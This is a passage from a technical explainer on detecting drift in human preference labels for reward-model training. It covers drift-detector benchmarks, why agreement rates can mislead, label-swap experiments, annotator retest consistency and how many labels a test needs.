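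A stricter guarantee would limit the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%. The stakes of all the bets must then total at most $1, so later bets get ever smaller stakes. For example, the bet starting at label j could get 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars. The bet that begins right after a change at label 2,000 then needs about 3,100 labels to reach $20, and one that begins after label 100,000 needs about 4,500. The delay grows without limit as the change comes later in the project.

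Shin and colleagues demonstrated an e-detector on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They looked for a rise in the average points difference from at most −1 to more than 1, and set the detector's average run length to at least 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The method allowed the team's average to vary before the change, as long as it stayed at or below −1. This is useful for preference data too, because disagreement rates vary with the prompts.

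### Which changes can be detected at all

Ramdas's 2026 paper also settled which changes can be detected when observations are independent and follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. A change counts as detectable if the delay becomes negligible compared with the average run length as the company demands rarer false alarms, while the n/γ limit on early false alarms still holds.

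Ramdas proves that changes are detectable exactly when a certain list of yes-or-no tests exists. Each test uses a fixed number of observations, and the list may be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered. Every possible new distribution must pass at least one of the tests more often than any unchanged distribution does. If such a list exists, the delay need only grow with the logarithm of the average run length. For the rise from 30% to 35%, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 400 labels to the delay.

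There are three cases:

| Case | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One test works for every change | Disagreement rises by at least two points | One limit on the delay covers all such changes |
| Each change has a test, but no single one works for all | Disagreement rises by any amount | Every rise is detectable, but small ones can take arbitrarily long |
| No such list exists | The change leaves the distribution of the recorded data the same | The delay is at least half the target run length |

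The delay in detecting a rise in an average grows with the inverse square of the rise's size. A 2.5-point rise in disagreement therefore takes about four times as many labels to detect as a five-point rise. In theory, with a target run length of 100,000 labels, any detector that satisfies the n/γ limit has a worst average delay of at least about 690 labels for the five-point rise.

The third case matters for preference data because opposite changes can cancel. For example, if half of the forty annotators moved from choosing the long answer 60% of the time to 80%, and the other half moved from 60% to 40%, the overall rate would stay at 60%. No detector can find this change from individual choices without annotator identities, but it can be found from pairs of labels by the same annotator. An annotator's choices on two such comparisons would match 52% of the time before the change and an average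 of 60% of the time afterwards.

Ramdas's proof assumes that observations are independent, but real preference labels are not. A change that is detectable in theory may also be too small to find with the number of labels a company can afford.

### The 2026 benchmarks

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices and gas sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a fixed number of items after the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. For each dataset, they chose the detectors' settings using the other six.

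Of their four kinds of change, "class swap" is the closest to a new annotation standard. In a class swap, all items from one class start to receive the label of another. The table gives the results for eight detectors. Recall is the share of changes detected, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1. SEED compares short-term with long-term statistics, STEPD is the proportions test from the previous section, and GMA is another moving-average chart.

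| Detector | F1, sudden | Recall, sudden | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| GMA | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| DDM | 0.09 | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| EWMA | 0.03 | 5% | 3% | 4% |

About three-quarters of alarms were false when the change was gradual, even with the two best detectors. GMA detected every change because it raised alarms almost constantly. Page–Hinkley and EWMA did badly with every setting tested.

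Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift, and most detectors had lower median F1 scores for it on the real datasets. But on three artificial data streams, nearly all the scores were higher for gradual drift. On one of them, ADWIN scored 0.04 for sudden drift and 0.54 for gradual drift. The scoring may be part of the reason. On the real datasets, an alarm for gradual drift counted as correct if it came during the transition or the usual allowance after it, a period twice as long as for a sudden change. A detector with frequent alarms is more likely to raise one in a longer period by chance, which could also explain why DDM's recall rose from 21% to 78%.

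Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, examined how much such choices matter. In one experiment, they ran the same detectors on the errors of three classifiers, using a single artificial stream with gradual drift. The classifiers were naive Bayes, which is a simple probabilistic classifier; a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which can also revise itself after a change.

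| Classifier | Detector | Items between false alarms | Average delay | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |
| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |

On a score that combines the three measures, DDM was the best of three detectors with Naive Bayes and the worst with the ordinary tree. The delays can also mislead, because they include only the changes a detector found. For example, DDM's excellent-looking delay of 358 items with the adaptive tree leaves out the four in five changes it missed.

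Cerqueira and colleagues report that their ranking of detectors was largely stable across classifiers, but their figures include an exception. On the electricity data with class swaps, Page–Hinkley's F1 score rose from 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree to 0.78 with OzaBoost, a method that combines many classifiers. This moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to a tie for second place.

In their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, using one simple type of classifier with nine settings. ADWIN detected the largest share of changes, and ADWIN, CUSUM and SEED were among the fastest. But ADWIN and SEED produced more false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM were slower and produced fewer. Page–Hinkley's overall score was competitive, though it did poorly in the other benchmark.

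Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Iovine and colleagues used default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned theirs, and STEPD's strong result depended largely on this tuning. The two benchmarks also count repeated alarms differently. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm and then five alarms after a single change. Cerqueira and colleagues count all five as correct, for a precision of 83%. Iovine and colleagues count only the first as correct and ignore the other four, for a precision of 50%.

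Neither benchmark used preference labels, so the company should test detectors on its own data. It could take a long stretch of labels that it believes to be stable, reverse about 7% of those that agree with the reward model, which raises disagreement from 30% to 35%, and see how soon each detector raises an alarm. Running the detectors on the untouched labels would give their false alarm rates. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their data first, but the company should not shuffle individual labels, because that breaks up runs of labels from the same annotator. Those runs can cause false alarms in practice, so a test without them would make the detectors look more reliable than they are.

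## What a reward model's accuracy can and cannot reveal

Most of these detectors track a model's errors, which in the company's data would be new labels that disagree with the reward model. Even a perfect detector could therefore only detect a change in the share of labels that disagree. That share can rise even if annotators' standards stay the same, and a change in standards may leave it level.

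### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B with probability p. A reward model that scores A higher agrees with a share p of the labels, and one that scores B higher agrees with 1 − p. No model can do better than the larger share, so the average of the larger share over all comparisons is a ceiling on agreement. Agreement falls if the ceiling falls, or if the reward model favours the less popular response more often.

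The company's five-point drop could mean that annotators have become more divided or that they have reversed some of their preferences. Suppose annotators originally split 70:30 on every comparison, and the reward model always favours the response that was more popular then. Agreement would fall from 70% to 65% if every split narrowed to 65:35. It would also fall to 65% if the split reversed to 30:70 on one comparison in eight, since 7/8 × 70% + 1/8 × 30% = 65%.

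The two effects can also cancel. If the splits widened to 75:25 while annotators reversed their view on a tenth of comparisons, agreement would be 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, the same as before. A detector that measures only overall agreement would miss this change.

In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove that if the lowest achievable error stays constant, then with enough data and a good learning algorithm, a model's error rises exactly when a newly trained model would do better. If the lowest achievable error changes, a detector that relies on the model's error can raise false alarms and miss real changes. They also tested eight kinds of classifier on 11 datasets and found that a change in the inputs alone significantly lowered accuracy in nearly every case.

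### When the policy improves

The lowest achievable error on preference data is unlikely to stay constant, because the policy that generates the responses keeps changing. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) shows how large the effect can be. Annotators compared responses from two versions of the model and rated how much better their choice was. The helpfulness reward model agreed with 80.7% of the choices rated significantly better, 67.5% of those rated better, 60.9% of those rated slightly better, and 54.7% of those rated negligibly better or unsure.

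As the policy improved, more pairs fell into the bottom category. If a fifth of all comparisons moved there from the top category, agreement would fall by 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 points. That would account for the company's whole drop without any change in its annotators. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones, so the prompts were changing at the same time as the responses.

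Later research supports the link between close comparisons and disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality. People are probably less consistent on such pairs too. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments after three days, they chose the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better, though the second figure comes from only 29 comparisons.

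A new policy can also lower agreement by writing responses unlike those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that more data on the old kind of response would not necessarily prevent this. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the approximation that best fits the old responses may fit the new ones poorly. Meta therefore collected fresh labels on its latest model's responses before each new round of training.

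Both effects are virtual drift caused by the training process. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy generates the reward model's training data, and the reward model then shapes the next policy. Retraining on new labels helps with unfamiliar responses, but it can't make annotators agree on close calls.

The company can partly correct for closer comparisons by using the Bradley–Terry model to predict the agreement rate from the gaps between the reward model's scores. If the average prediction had fallen from 70% to 66% between the two weeks, only one percentage point of the drop would remain unexplained. But the correction may be unreliable on unfamiliar responses, where the scores can be far off.

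### Alarms without a diagnosis

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested whether detectors can distinguish real drift, where the rule linking inputs to labels changes, from virtual drift, where only the inputs change. The main experiment used four kinds of artificial stream, each with 20,000 items. The rule changed in two kinds, only the inputs changed in a third, and nothing changed in the fourth. Any change came at the halfway point, and Oda ran each kind ten times.

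| Detector | What it watches | False alarms | Real drift missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% on one kind of stream |
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% |
| EDDM | Errors | 100% | Not reported |
| Page–Hinkley | Errors | 13% | 5% |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | 100% |
| Oda's monitor | Inputs and labels | 0% | 0% |

The error-based detectors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Oda counts these alarms as wrong diagnoses of real drift. An alarm doesn't identify the type of drift, but the usual response, retraining the model, assumes that the drift is real. D3, a classifier meant to tell old data from new, missed every change in the rule because it used only the inputs.

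Oda's monitor uses an identity from information theory:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

Z is the window an item comes from, X is the input and Y is the label. The left side measures how much the input and label together reveal about whether an item is old or new. The first term on the right measures how much the input reveals alone, which indicates virtual drift. The second measures what the label adds, and is zero if P(y | x) is unchanged. The monitor estimates both terms with the two-classifier method described earlier, in which only one classifier is given the label.

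With windows of equal size, the inputs and label together can give at most ln 2 nats of information about which window an example came from, which is enough to identify the window with certainty. If the inputs alone give nearly that much, the label can add almost none, even if the labeling rule has changed completely. The monitor then reports that the windows are "incomparable". In preference data, a distinctive phrase in a new policy's answers could be enough to cause this.

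The monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. It needed 500 to 1,650 items to detect a change. It would probably do worse on preference labels, because pairs of long texts are much harder to classify than the inputs in these streams.

Oda also measured the effects of a wrong diagnosis. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. On one of the streams where the rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. The effects would be different for the company because it collects new labels every week anyway. Its worst mistake would be to discard sound old labels because of an alarm caused only by closer comparisons.

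### Testing on labels from the same period

Retraining a reward model can hide a change in the annotators' standard. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time in spring and 30% in autumn. The table shows how often reward models trained on different labels would agree with each season's choices.

| Training labels | Agreement with spring labels | Agreement with autumn labels |
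|---|---|---|
| Spring | 70% | 30% |
| Autumn | 30% | 70% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 50% |

A company that tests each season's reward model on labels from that season can get 70% accuracy in two seasons even if its annotators reversed their view between them. Meta's test for Llama 2 had a similar limitation, because Meta set aside 1,000 labels from each batch for testing and trained on the rest. Such tests measure how well a reward model has learned its labels, but they can miss a change in the annotators' standard because it affects the training and test labels alike.

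The company should therefore keep an old reward model and an old set of test labels. Testing the new model on old labels, as Meta did in *CharacterFlywheel*, is especially useful because a better policy cannot make the responses in old comparisons closer in quality. A more direct check is to have annotators judge old comparisons again, much as *Who Drifted* (2026) has AI judges re-score a fixed set of items.

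### Wu's experiments with swapped labels

Even a test set with reliable labels can fail to reveal a serious problem in the training data. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) examined this in experiments on annotators, AI judges and reward models.

In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they saw the chosen response on a new page and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to point out the switch in 91% of these 200 cases.

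This does not mean that 91% of the preferences were empty. In 42 cases, the participant's reason matched the response on the page, so the person was defending a choice they had not made. In 69 cases, the reason still matched the original choice, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. The study suggests that asking annotators to explain a label is an unreliable way to find errors. It does not show that preference labels drift, because the participants made their choices before the switch.

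Replacing annotators with AI judges might not solve the problem. Wu had 15 language models compare responses, then told each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

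In the next experiment, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained two kinds of reward model on the result, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma (2 billion). Wu left the 8,552 test labels unchanged.

Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The score margins, which are the gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, shrank much faster. Swapping 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, and swapping 33% halved Gemma's.

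A little algebra explains the difference. If annotators choose A with probability p and someone swaps a random share s of the labels, the share favouring A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If response A is preferred in p = 70% of comparisons and s = 30% of the labels are randomly swapped, the labels favour A 58% of the time. A reward model with enough data would still rank the two responses correctly, but the best-fitting score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Random swaps shrink the margins without changing any favourite until the swap rate reaches 50%, when the labels contain no information.

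Smaller margins are not necessarily harmful, because halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty strength β, which developers can adjust. A worse ranking is the greater danger, and the ranking does get worse when data is limited. Wu tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The test used 200 prompts and up to 64 responses per prompt.

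The gain from this selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. At 50% it was close to zero, so the reward model's picks were no better than random ones. The scores it gave its picks still rose with N, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 32, even if the scores are meaningless. Higher test accuracy does not guarantee a better policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with 79.2% accuracy was more useful for training a policy than a later version with higher accuracy.

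Some statistical tests did detect the swapped labels:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Detection rate of McNemar's test | Two-sample test on five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% | Detected |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% | Detected |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% | Detected |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | Detected |

McNemar's test compares two models on the same test labels and counts only the cases where exactly one of them is right. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa disagreed with the original model on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. In a test set of 8,552 pairs, that is about 522 pairs against 445, which gives a z of 2.5. Comparing the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate test sets would give a z of only about 1.3.

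The two-sample test by Rastogi and colleagues required training five models on each set of labels. Wu notes that developers rarely have several models or a reference model they know to be clean. The company could prepare by keeping a model and test labels from a period it trusts.

In these experiments, Wu swapped labels at random or, in a further test, swapped those of the easiest or hardest 30% of pairs. Swapping the hardest pairs did far more damage. None of these swaps simulated a new standard, because they did not follow a rule that an annotator might adopt, such as preferring shorter answers.

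A consistent new standard could have the opposite effects. If annotators all came to prefer shorter answers, they could be as predictable as before, and a reward model trained only on their new labels could have margins as large as the old model's. But its accuracy on the old test labels might fall sharply. If annotators who split 70:30 reversed their view on 10% of comparisons, accuracy would fall by 4 points, compared with 0.9 points in Wu's experiment with 10% random swaps. Wu's results are a good reason to monitor margins for noise, but they don't show that margins are better than accuracy at revealing a changed standard.

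### Small changes in a large average

A large change in a small group of prompts can also have little effect on the overall agreement rate. If agreement falls from 70% to 40% on medical questions, which make up 5% of the company's prompts, overall agreement falls by only 1.5 points. With 2,000 labels a week, comparing the weeks before and after the change gives an expected z of about 1.0. Comparing only the 100 medical questions from each week gives 4.3.

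*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) used artificial loan applications to test whether drift detectors can detect changes that affect only some of the data. In one example, a classifier's accuracy fell to zero for 2% of applicants, but its overall accuracy fell by only about two points. The four detectors tested, including DDM and EDDM, were nearly perfect when the change affected at least about 10% of the data. None worked well for smaller groups, even though the researchers had tuned them on the same kind of data.

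Monitoring groups separately helps detect small changes. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) introduces DriftInspector, which tracks performance in many subgroups and missed fewer small changes than detectors that used only the overall figure. But testing more groups, like testing more often, raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing a 5% false alarm rate among 20 prompt types raises the required z to about 3.0, which the change in medical questions would still be expected to exceed.

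A change may also affect only some criteria or some people. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated changes in users' preferences using PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. Among users whose preferences had changed, those who cared most about helpfulness, fluency or factuality had the largest prediction errors. Creativity and values showed no such pattern. The PEARL system keeps a running average of each user's errors. With only 50 labels per annotator per week, the company would need to average errors over more than a week, because chance alone typically moves one annotator's weekly agreement rate by about 6.5 points.

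### What to monitor instead

*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) recommends tracking statistics about the data as well as the error rate, partly because some detectors raise alarms even when a model improves. For preference data, several quantities are more informative than overall agreement:

| Quantity | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement compared with what score margins predict | A drop that closer comparisons do not explain | Scores may be wrong on unfamiliar responses |
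| Average margin of newly trained models | More noise, or a mixture of standards | Can miss a consistent new standard |
| Feature weights for each period | Which criterion has changed | Covers only features the company measures |
| Agreement by prompt type | A change in a small group | Few labels per type |
| Agreement between old and new models on fixed comparisons | A change in what the models learned | Two models can differ by chance |

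Feature weights would help the company test its suspicion about length. In a simple version, the company would separate the comparisons where the reward model favours the longer answer from those where it favours the shorter one. If annotators had become careless, their agreement with the model would fall in both groups. If they had come to prefer shorter answers, it would fall in the first group and rise in the second, say from 70% to 60% and from 70% to 78%. If 70% of comparisons were in the first group, overall agreement would be about 65%.

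Keswani and colleagues tracked such changes more formally in their study of kidney allocation. They fitted a model to each person's 60 choices in each session and calculated how far the importance of each feature had moved between sessions. They also had each pair of models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and measured how far their agreement exceeded chance. Because both models predict the same comparisons, differences between their predictions cannot come from a new mix of prompts or responses in the test.

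Sixty choices are too few to estimate eight feature weights precisely, so two models of the same person could differ even if that person's standard had not changed. The company's weekly models would have the same problem. To estimate how large such differences usually are, the company could split one week's labels at random, fit a model to each half, and compare the two. A change between weeks is worth investigating only if it is clearly larger than the difference between two halves of the same size from a single week.

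## Telling drift from noise

Comparing two random halves of one week's labels doesn't show how much labels vary from week to week, because both halves come from the same people in the same week. If the annotators were tired or rushed, that affects both halves equally. The company's five-point drop in agreement could therefore be much larger than the difference between two random halves and still disappear within a month.

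### Four sources of variation

Suppose an annotator chooses a long answer over a short one in March, then chooses the short one in September. The difference may be due to chance, since people do not always judge a close call the same way. Fatigue, stress or another temporary state may have affected one of the choices. Or the annotator's standard may have changed permanently. If two different people gave the labels, they may always have disagreed about length.

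Chance, temporary states and stable differences between annotators can all occur while standards stay fixed, so they count as noise. Asking again helps to separate them from a lasting change:

| Source | Same annotator, an hour later | Same annotator, months later | Another annotator, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Answers may differ | Answers may differ | Answers may differ |
| Stable differences | No effect | No effect | Answers may differ |
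| Temporary states | Little effect | Answers may differ | Answers may differ, unless both share the state |
| Lasting change | Little effect | Answers may differ | Little effect, if everyone has changed alike |

Whether a state counts as temporary or as recurring drift depends on how long it lasts. The distinction affects what the company does next, because a reward model retrained on labels from a bad month would be out of date once the annotators recovered.

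*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large some of these sources can be. Three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Of the variance from random factors, 29.1% came from annotators being generally generous or harsh, 22.9% from particular annotators liking particular items, and 7.3% from the items themselves. Another 32.6% was residual noise. General harshness would mostly cancel in a pairwise choice, but liking particular items would not. The residual can contain both chance and temporary states, and separating them requires the same people to rate the same items again.

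With only three annotators, a change of staff can look like a change in the models. Leaving out one annotator moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out another moved it to last.

### Two histories with the same data

Most preference datasets have one label per comparison and no annotator identities. Suppose the company's software sends each comparison to one of the forty annotators at random, and that the long answer wins 70% of the time in one month and 65% in the next. Here are two histories that would produce these figures:

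- All forty annotators are somewhat unpredictable. Each chooses the long answer 70% of the time in the first month and, being a little more distracted, 65% of the time in the second.
- No annotator is ever unpredictable. In the first month, 28 of them always choose the long answer and 12 always choose the short one. Then two of the 28 change their minds for good, which leaves 26 out of 40, or 65%.

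Suppose each label is an independent draw, with a 70% chance of favouring the long answer in the first month and a 65% chance in the second. Everyone's choices could have become slightly noisier, or two people could have reversed their standard. Both changes would produce the same data, so collecting a million labels would only measure the two percentages more precisely.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this limit. They score a choice of response A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and describe each comparison with three quantities. The average score is μ. The variance between annotators' personal averages is τ, which measures lasting disagreement. The third, α, is the share of judgments in which the annotator has no preference and chooses only because the software requires it. If such forced choices are equally likely to go either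 way, anonymous labels reveal μ and nothing else. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

In the first month of the example, μ is 0.4. If every annotator has a preference, so that α is 0, τ can be anything from 0, as in the first history, to 0.84, as in the second. In a third kind of history, annotators are indifferent in up to 60% of judgments. Some hidden indifference is likely in practice. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer that two responses were about the same, and did so in 148 of 821 judgments.

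Asking the same annotator twice resolves part of the ambiguity. Saravanan and colleagues show that

disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2

In the first month, two different annotators would disagree 42% of the time in either history. An annotator who judged the same comparison twice that month would give different answers 42% of the time in the first history, but never in the second. Repeating a comparison after the change would also help distinguish the histories, because annotators would match their earlier choice 56% of the time in the first and 95% of the time in the second, where only two of the forty annotators have switched.

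The proof assumes that annotators' tendencies are stable, so it does not cover drift. If an annotator's standard changes between the two labels, the formula counts the resulting disagreement as chance and underestimates τ.

Linking labels from the same person also helps in training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that anonymous labels are not enough to learn the average of users' scoring functions, but DPO can partly correct for differences between users if each label comes with another from the same person.

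### How often people contradict themselves

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, is the most direct measurement of how consistently people repeat their preference labels. Its ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 77%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed seven or eight comparisons.

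The other 24 cases are not necessarily reversals. Participants had expressed a preference in all 75 comparisons the first time, but the second time they could also answer "about the same". The researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed substantially in how they used personal information about the participant, so the result may not apply to ordinary comparisons.

The company can't use a retest figure from another project as its own noise level. Stable annotators working on the same comparisons would agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, because τ is a variance and cannot be negative. But the 68% retest figure is lower than two published rates of agreement between different people. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives 77% for agreement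 between researchers and annotators in an earlier project on summaries. The gap must come from differences in tasks and answer scales, or from some change in the ten participants over the three days.

Disagreement between annotators is much better documented than how consistently the same annotator answers when repeating a comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences on about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Without such repeats, we can't tell whether these figures reflect lasting differences in taste, chance, or both.

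Some judgments are much more repeatable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Later in the session, each annotator rated three of the pairs again, with the responses in the opposite order. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeated ratings matched the originals and the other eight differed by one point. Ratings from two different annotators were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people, although some annotators may have remembered their earlier ratings.

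One part of a judgment can also be stable while another changes. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each one, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times but gave the segments different labels. This is one person doing an unusual task, but something similar could happen with preference labels. An annotator might notice the same differences between two responses both times but change their mind about which difference matters.

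### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people score responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted an annotator's ratings of two similar items as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

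| Dataset | Minimum similarity | Pairs of ratings | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.9 | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 0.7 | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Neither percentage is a retest rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same prompt and the same response. In the other 71, the annotator may have given different scores because one response was better. A robustness check with a far wider pool of PRISM ratings gives a rate of 54% to 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs an analyst includes.

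The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which 100 annotators rated. In four of these pairs, the prompts differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Annotators rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which is sensible but counts as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. In the other three pairs, both prompts make the same request in different words, and 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

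Even so, some of the inconsistency is hard to explain away. In the 44 PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by cause, scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and this person's standard for greetings is unlikely to have changed twice.

A large change in a score doesn't always reverse a preference. If an annotator scores one response 80 and another 40, either score could move by 15 points and the first response would still score higher. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms show that people's judgments of AI responses and prompts can be very noisy, but we can't tell from them how often people's pairwise choices would change.

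### The direction of reversals

A retest agreement of 68% may look like evidence that people changed their minds within three days. But suppose an annotator's standard is perfectly stable and, in every comparison, the annotator has an 80% chance of choosing one response and a 20% chance of choosing the other. The annotator makes the same choice twice with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

So chance alone can produce exactly the observed figure. An annotator who was certain about 36% of comparisons and guessed on the rest would also have a retest agreement of 68%. An annotator who was never unsure but had adopted a new standard that reversed 32% of choices would have the same agreement. Their rates of disagreement are identical, so we can't use the rate to tell them apart.

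The direction of the reversals is better evidence of drift. Suppose an annotator judges the same comparison twice, with a fixed probability p of choosing the longer answer each time. The chance of choosing the longer answer first and the shorter one second is p(1 − p). The opposite order is equally likely, even if the annotator strongly prefers long answers. With a stable standard, reversals towards shorter answers should therefore be about as common as reversals towards longer ones.

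Suppose all 24 mismatches in the retest had been reversals between a longer and a shorter answer. If the reversals were only noise, the expected split would be 12 to 12. If 18 had gone towards the shorter answer and 6 towards the longer one, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.02, the same as for 24 tosses of a fair coin. This calculation is an exact version of McNemar's test, applied to two judgements from the same person instead of two models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does not report how the mismatches split by length, so these numbers are only an illustration.

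The company should choose which comparisons to repeat without looking at their original labels. If it repeated only those in which the annotator had first chosen the short answer, every reversal would go towards the long one. It should also decide in advance to test length, because a search through many features will probably turn up an uneven split somewhere.

Carelessness can also produce an uneven split. Suppose an annotator chooses the longer answer 80% of the time in the first session but only 60% in the second, purely from lack of attention. Then 32% of comparisons switch from the longer answer to the shorter one, and 12% switch the other way. To guard against this, the company could repeat equal numbers of comparisons in which its reward model favours the longer and the shorter answer. Carelessness would then switch equal numbers of choices in each direction, provided it affects both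 groups equally.

With 24 reversals, the test detects only large changes. If 18 of them go towards shorter answers and 6 towards longer ones, the share of wins for longer answers across the 75 comparisons has fallen by 16 percentage points. Even if the true rate of reversals towards shorter answers is three-quarters, there is only about a 61% chance that a sample of 24 will split 18–6 or more. If one or two people made most of the reversals, the p-value of 0.02 would also overstate the evidence that annotators in general had changed.

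### How many labels it takes

For comparisons that nobody repeats, the company depends on changes in overall rates. The number of independent labels it needs in each of two windows is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For agreement rates of 70% and 65%, n is about 1,370. The company's 2,000 labels a week would be enough if they were independent.

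Labels from the same annotator tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance on a scale where 0 means that two labels from one annotator are no more alike than labels from different people. If each annotator contributes m labels, the required number grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Even this small a correlation implies sizeable differences between annotators. If the average annotator agrees with the reward model on 67.5% of comparisons, individual rates would typically differ from that by about 10 points. The table shows how this affects the company's comparison of two weeks.

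| Correlation | Design effect | Labels needed per window | z for the five-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,370 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 2,040 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 4,730 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 8,090 | 1.4 |

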